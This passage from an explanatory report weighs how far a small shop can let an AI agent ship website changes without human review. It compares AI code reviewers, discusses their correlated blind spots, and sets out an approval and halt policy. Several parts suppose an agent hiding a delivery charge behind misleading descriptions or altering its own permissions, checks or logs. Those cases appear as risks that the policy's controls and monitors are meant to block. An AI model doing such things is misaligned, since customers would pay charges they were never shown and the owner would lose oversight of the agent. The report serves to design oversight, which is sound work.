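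*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar model, trained on 2,980 past changes at Amazon's Prime Video, of which 149 had caused incidents. The model found 79% of the risky changes, and 93% of its warnings were correct. A language model that judged the changes directly found almost as many, but only 16% of its warnings were correct. If 25 of 500 changes were risky, both would find about 20, but the trained model would flag 21 changes in total and the language model 124.

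Only 12% of the warnings from a simpler statistical model using the same measurements were correct. The gap is surprisingly large, so the result needs repeating elsewhere. The example shop couldn't copy the method because it doesn't have 149 past incidents to learn from. A model trained on outages also probably wouldn't detect a working page that hides a charge.

The shop can also check its reviewers. According to Fintech News Singapore, the regulator behind Singapore's framework warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much when it has worked well before. Each year, the auditor could add a few deliberately bad proposals to the owner's approval queue, with software blocking them from going live. The share the owner rejects would replace the guessed value of d, the reviewer's catch rate, in the break-even rule.

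### Can a second AI model do the checking?

The best evidence comes from tests of AI code reviewers, which have improved quickly. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes from 98 open-source projects. Each change contained a bug that people had later confirmed, but the reviewers weren't told this. The best reviewer, running on Claude Opus 5, included the known bug among its top five findings in 71.9% of cases, at an average cost of about $3. Opus 4.6, a model from five months earlier, did so in 47.7%.

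Opus 5 also found 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had let through, so adding an AI reviewer to a human one is probably worth the money. Replacing the human is harder to justify, because even the best model missed more than a quarter of the known bugs, and results on one company's private code were up to 25.5% worse.

The reviewers also had trouble with the kinds of problem a shop's customers might notice. Their odds of catching a usability bug were less than half their odds of catching a functional one. In one case, every model approved faulty code because it was labelled as working as intended in its description and comments. A reviewer could make the same mistake if a site agent described a hidden delivery charge as a simpler price display.

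*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested older or smaller models as reviewers of 174 changes, and the best found only about a third of the known defects. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1% of them, although 78% of its comments were useful. An owner who sees mostly useful comments could easily think the tool is catching defects reliably. The paper recommends using such tools to help human reviewers, not to decide what goes live.

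A checker can also reject good changes. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that language models often judge correct code to be faulty, and that more elaborate instructions can make this worse. Suppose a checker flags 72% of harmful changes and 20% of harmless ones (the second figure is invented). Of the 500 changes, it would send seven harmful and 98 harmless ones to the owner and let three harmful ones through. The owner would have about a fifth as many changes to read, but would catch the seven harmful ones only if they kept reading carefully after so many false alarms.

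Adding more AI reviewers has limited benefit because they tend to miss the same bugs. GPT-5.6 Sol alone found 49.0% of the bugs that people had missed. Five independent reviewers with that success rate would find 97% of them. When Yang and colleagues combined five reviews by the same model, the top five findings covered only 53.6%, at more than five times the cost. The model that merged the reviews may have discarded some correct findings, but even the top ten covered only 57.6%. Three reviews from different models did no better than three from the same one.

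*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compares reviews by AI models of 30 pieces of code and writing with 150 planted errors. One review by the model that had produced the work and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the different model, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from combining the two. The study is a preprint by a single author, who couldn't fully verify some of the records.

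AI models may share more errors as they improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from random guessing. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and warns that people may come to depend on AI oversight just as models' errors become more alike.

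Results from code review and multiple-choice questions suggest using a second AI model as an extra filter after the fixed checks, though they are only rough guides to how well a model would judge a shop page. The second model could compare each change with the shop's written rules and price list, without seeing the first agent's explanation. It could send a change to the owner but never release one that a fixed check had blocked.

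### Companies that ship code nobody has read

Some companies have already dropped human review of code. StrongDM, a security software company, forbids people to write or review code, according to *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, by its chief technology officer (McCarthy, 2026). Willison (2026) relates this to what Dan Shapiro calls the "Dark Factory" level of AI use, where nobody looks at the code.

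People at StrongDM still decide what the software should do, which situations it must handle and what constraints apply. Agents write the code and test it in those situations, using replicas of outside services such as Slack. The example shop could do the same with a replica of its payment company's service. In one scenario, a customer might buy two shirts, return one and expect the right refund. Such tests should catch the misplaced decimal point and the failed courier orders if someone has written scenarios for them, but they wouldn't show whether real customers understand the page.

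StrongDM's account comes from the company itself, and outsiders have little basis for judging how often its code fails. The method is also expensive. McCarthy suggests that a company spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI use has room for improvement. If the example shop had one engineer, $1,000 would be a twelfth of the $12,000 it keeps each day after paying for its goods. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the practice inverts the usual way of assigning responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation isn't prepared for it.

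Meta has more data on a more cautious system called RADAR, which has put about 332,000 changes into the company's code. These include AI-written changes, mechanical edits and some code written by people. Most AI-written changes have to pass fixed rules, a risk score and an AI reviewer, which must give a score of at least eight out of ten for confidence that the change is safe. A person can then reject the change during a delay, and Meta can pause any use of RADAR that causes an incident.

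Adams and colleagues report that engineers reversed RADAR's changes a third as often as other changes, and that RADAR's changes caused incidents at one fiftieth the rate. RADAR handles only changes that already look safe, so these figures don't show that it reviews code better than people do. If the riskiest 10% of changes cause 60% of incidents, the other 90% have less than a tenth of the riskiest group's incident rate, whoever reviews them. A fair comparison would randomly assign similar low-risk changes to RADAR or to human review.

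Yang and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports shipping unread code only for narrow changes with minor consequences. Meta's practice largely fits that description, as would many of the small repairs a site agent makes.

### A one-page policy for the example shop

The owner could combine these measures in the policy below. Its numbers are illustrations, and another shop would need different ones.

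| Class | Changes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ships alone | Repairs, wording, layout, removal of form fields | Automatic checks pass, no more than three changes are in progress, and each starts with 5% of visitors. Any claim of higher sales needs a test with criteria fixed in advance. |
| Needs approval | Emails to customers, paid extras, subscriptions, new collection of personal data, new claims about products or delivery | The owner sees the old and new versions side by side, with an estimate of what customers could lose. |
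| Forbidden | Changes to prices or the returns policy, charges that appear later in the checkout, pre-ticked boxes, false urgency, credit decisions, deletion of records, changes to the agent's own permissions, checks or logs | The agent has no access, or software blocks the change. |

The owner is responsible for every change, including those the AI ships without human review. A named deputy can use the stop control when the owner is away, and the two practise using it every three months. An outside auditor inspects 50 changes a year, mostly risky ones, and reads a sample of complaints. The shop keeps 5% of visitors on an old version of the site for comparison.

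| What triggers a halt | What happens | Who can restart |
|---|---|---|
| Four page errors in an hour while 5% of visitors see a change | Software reverses the change | The agent, with a repaired version |
| A test basket's total differs from the price list | All releases stop and the last approved site returns | The owner |
| A finished test shows a gain above 15% | The change waits | The owner, after checking the page |
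| Refunds are more than half a point higher at the end of a test | Software reverses the change | The owner |
| Two complaints in a week about an unexpected charge | Software pauses the changes those customers saw | The owner |
| Nobody has signed Monday's report by noon on Tuesday | The agent ships nothing new and its tests end | The owner or deputy |

Under this policy, the shorter checkout form ships without the owner's approval after its test, because its gain of nearly 7% doesn't trigger a halt. The agent can't move the delivery charge to the last page at all. If it proposes a $3 gift-wrapping service, the owner has to approve it, and its checkbox must start unticked.

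How much time the policy saves depends on how many changes the agent makes. Suppose 500 changes a year, most of them small repairs, ship without approval, and another 40 need it. At half an hour each, reviewing all 540 would take 270 hours. Reviewing the 40 and auditing 50 of the others would take 45 hours, saving 225 hours, or $18,000 at $80 an hour. But if the shop makes only 70 changes a year, full review would cost $2,800, so the policy couldn't save more than that.
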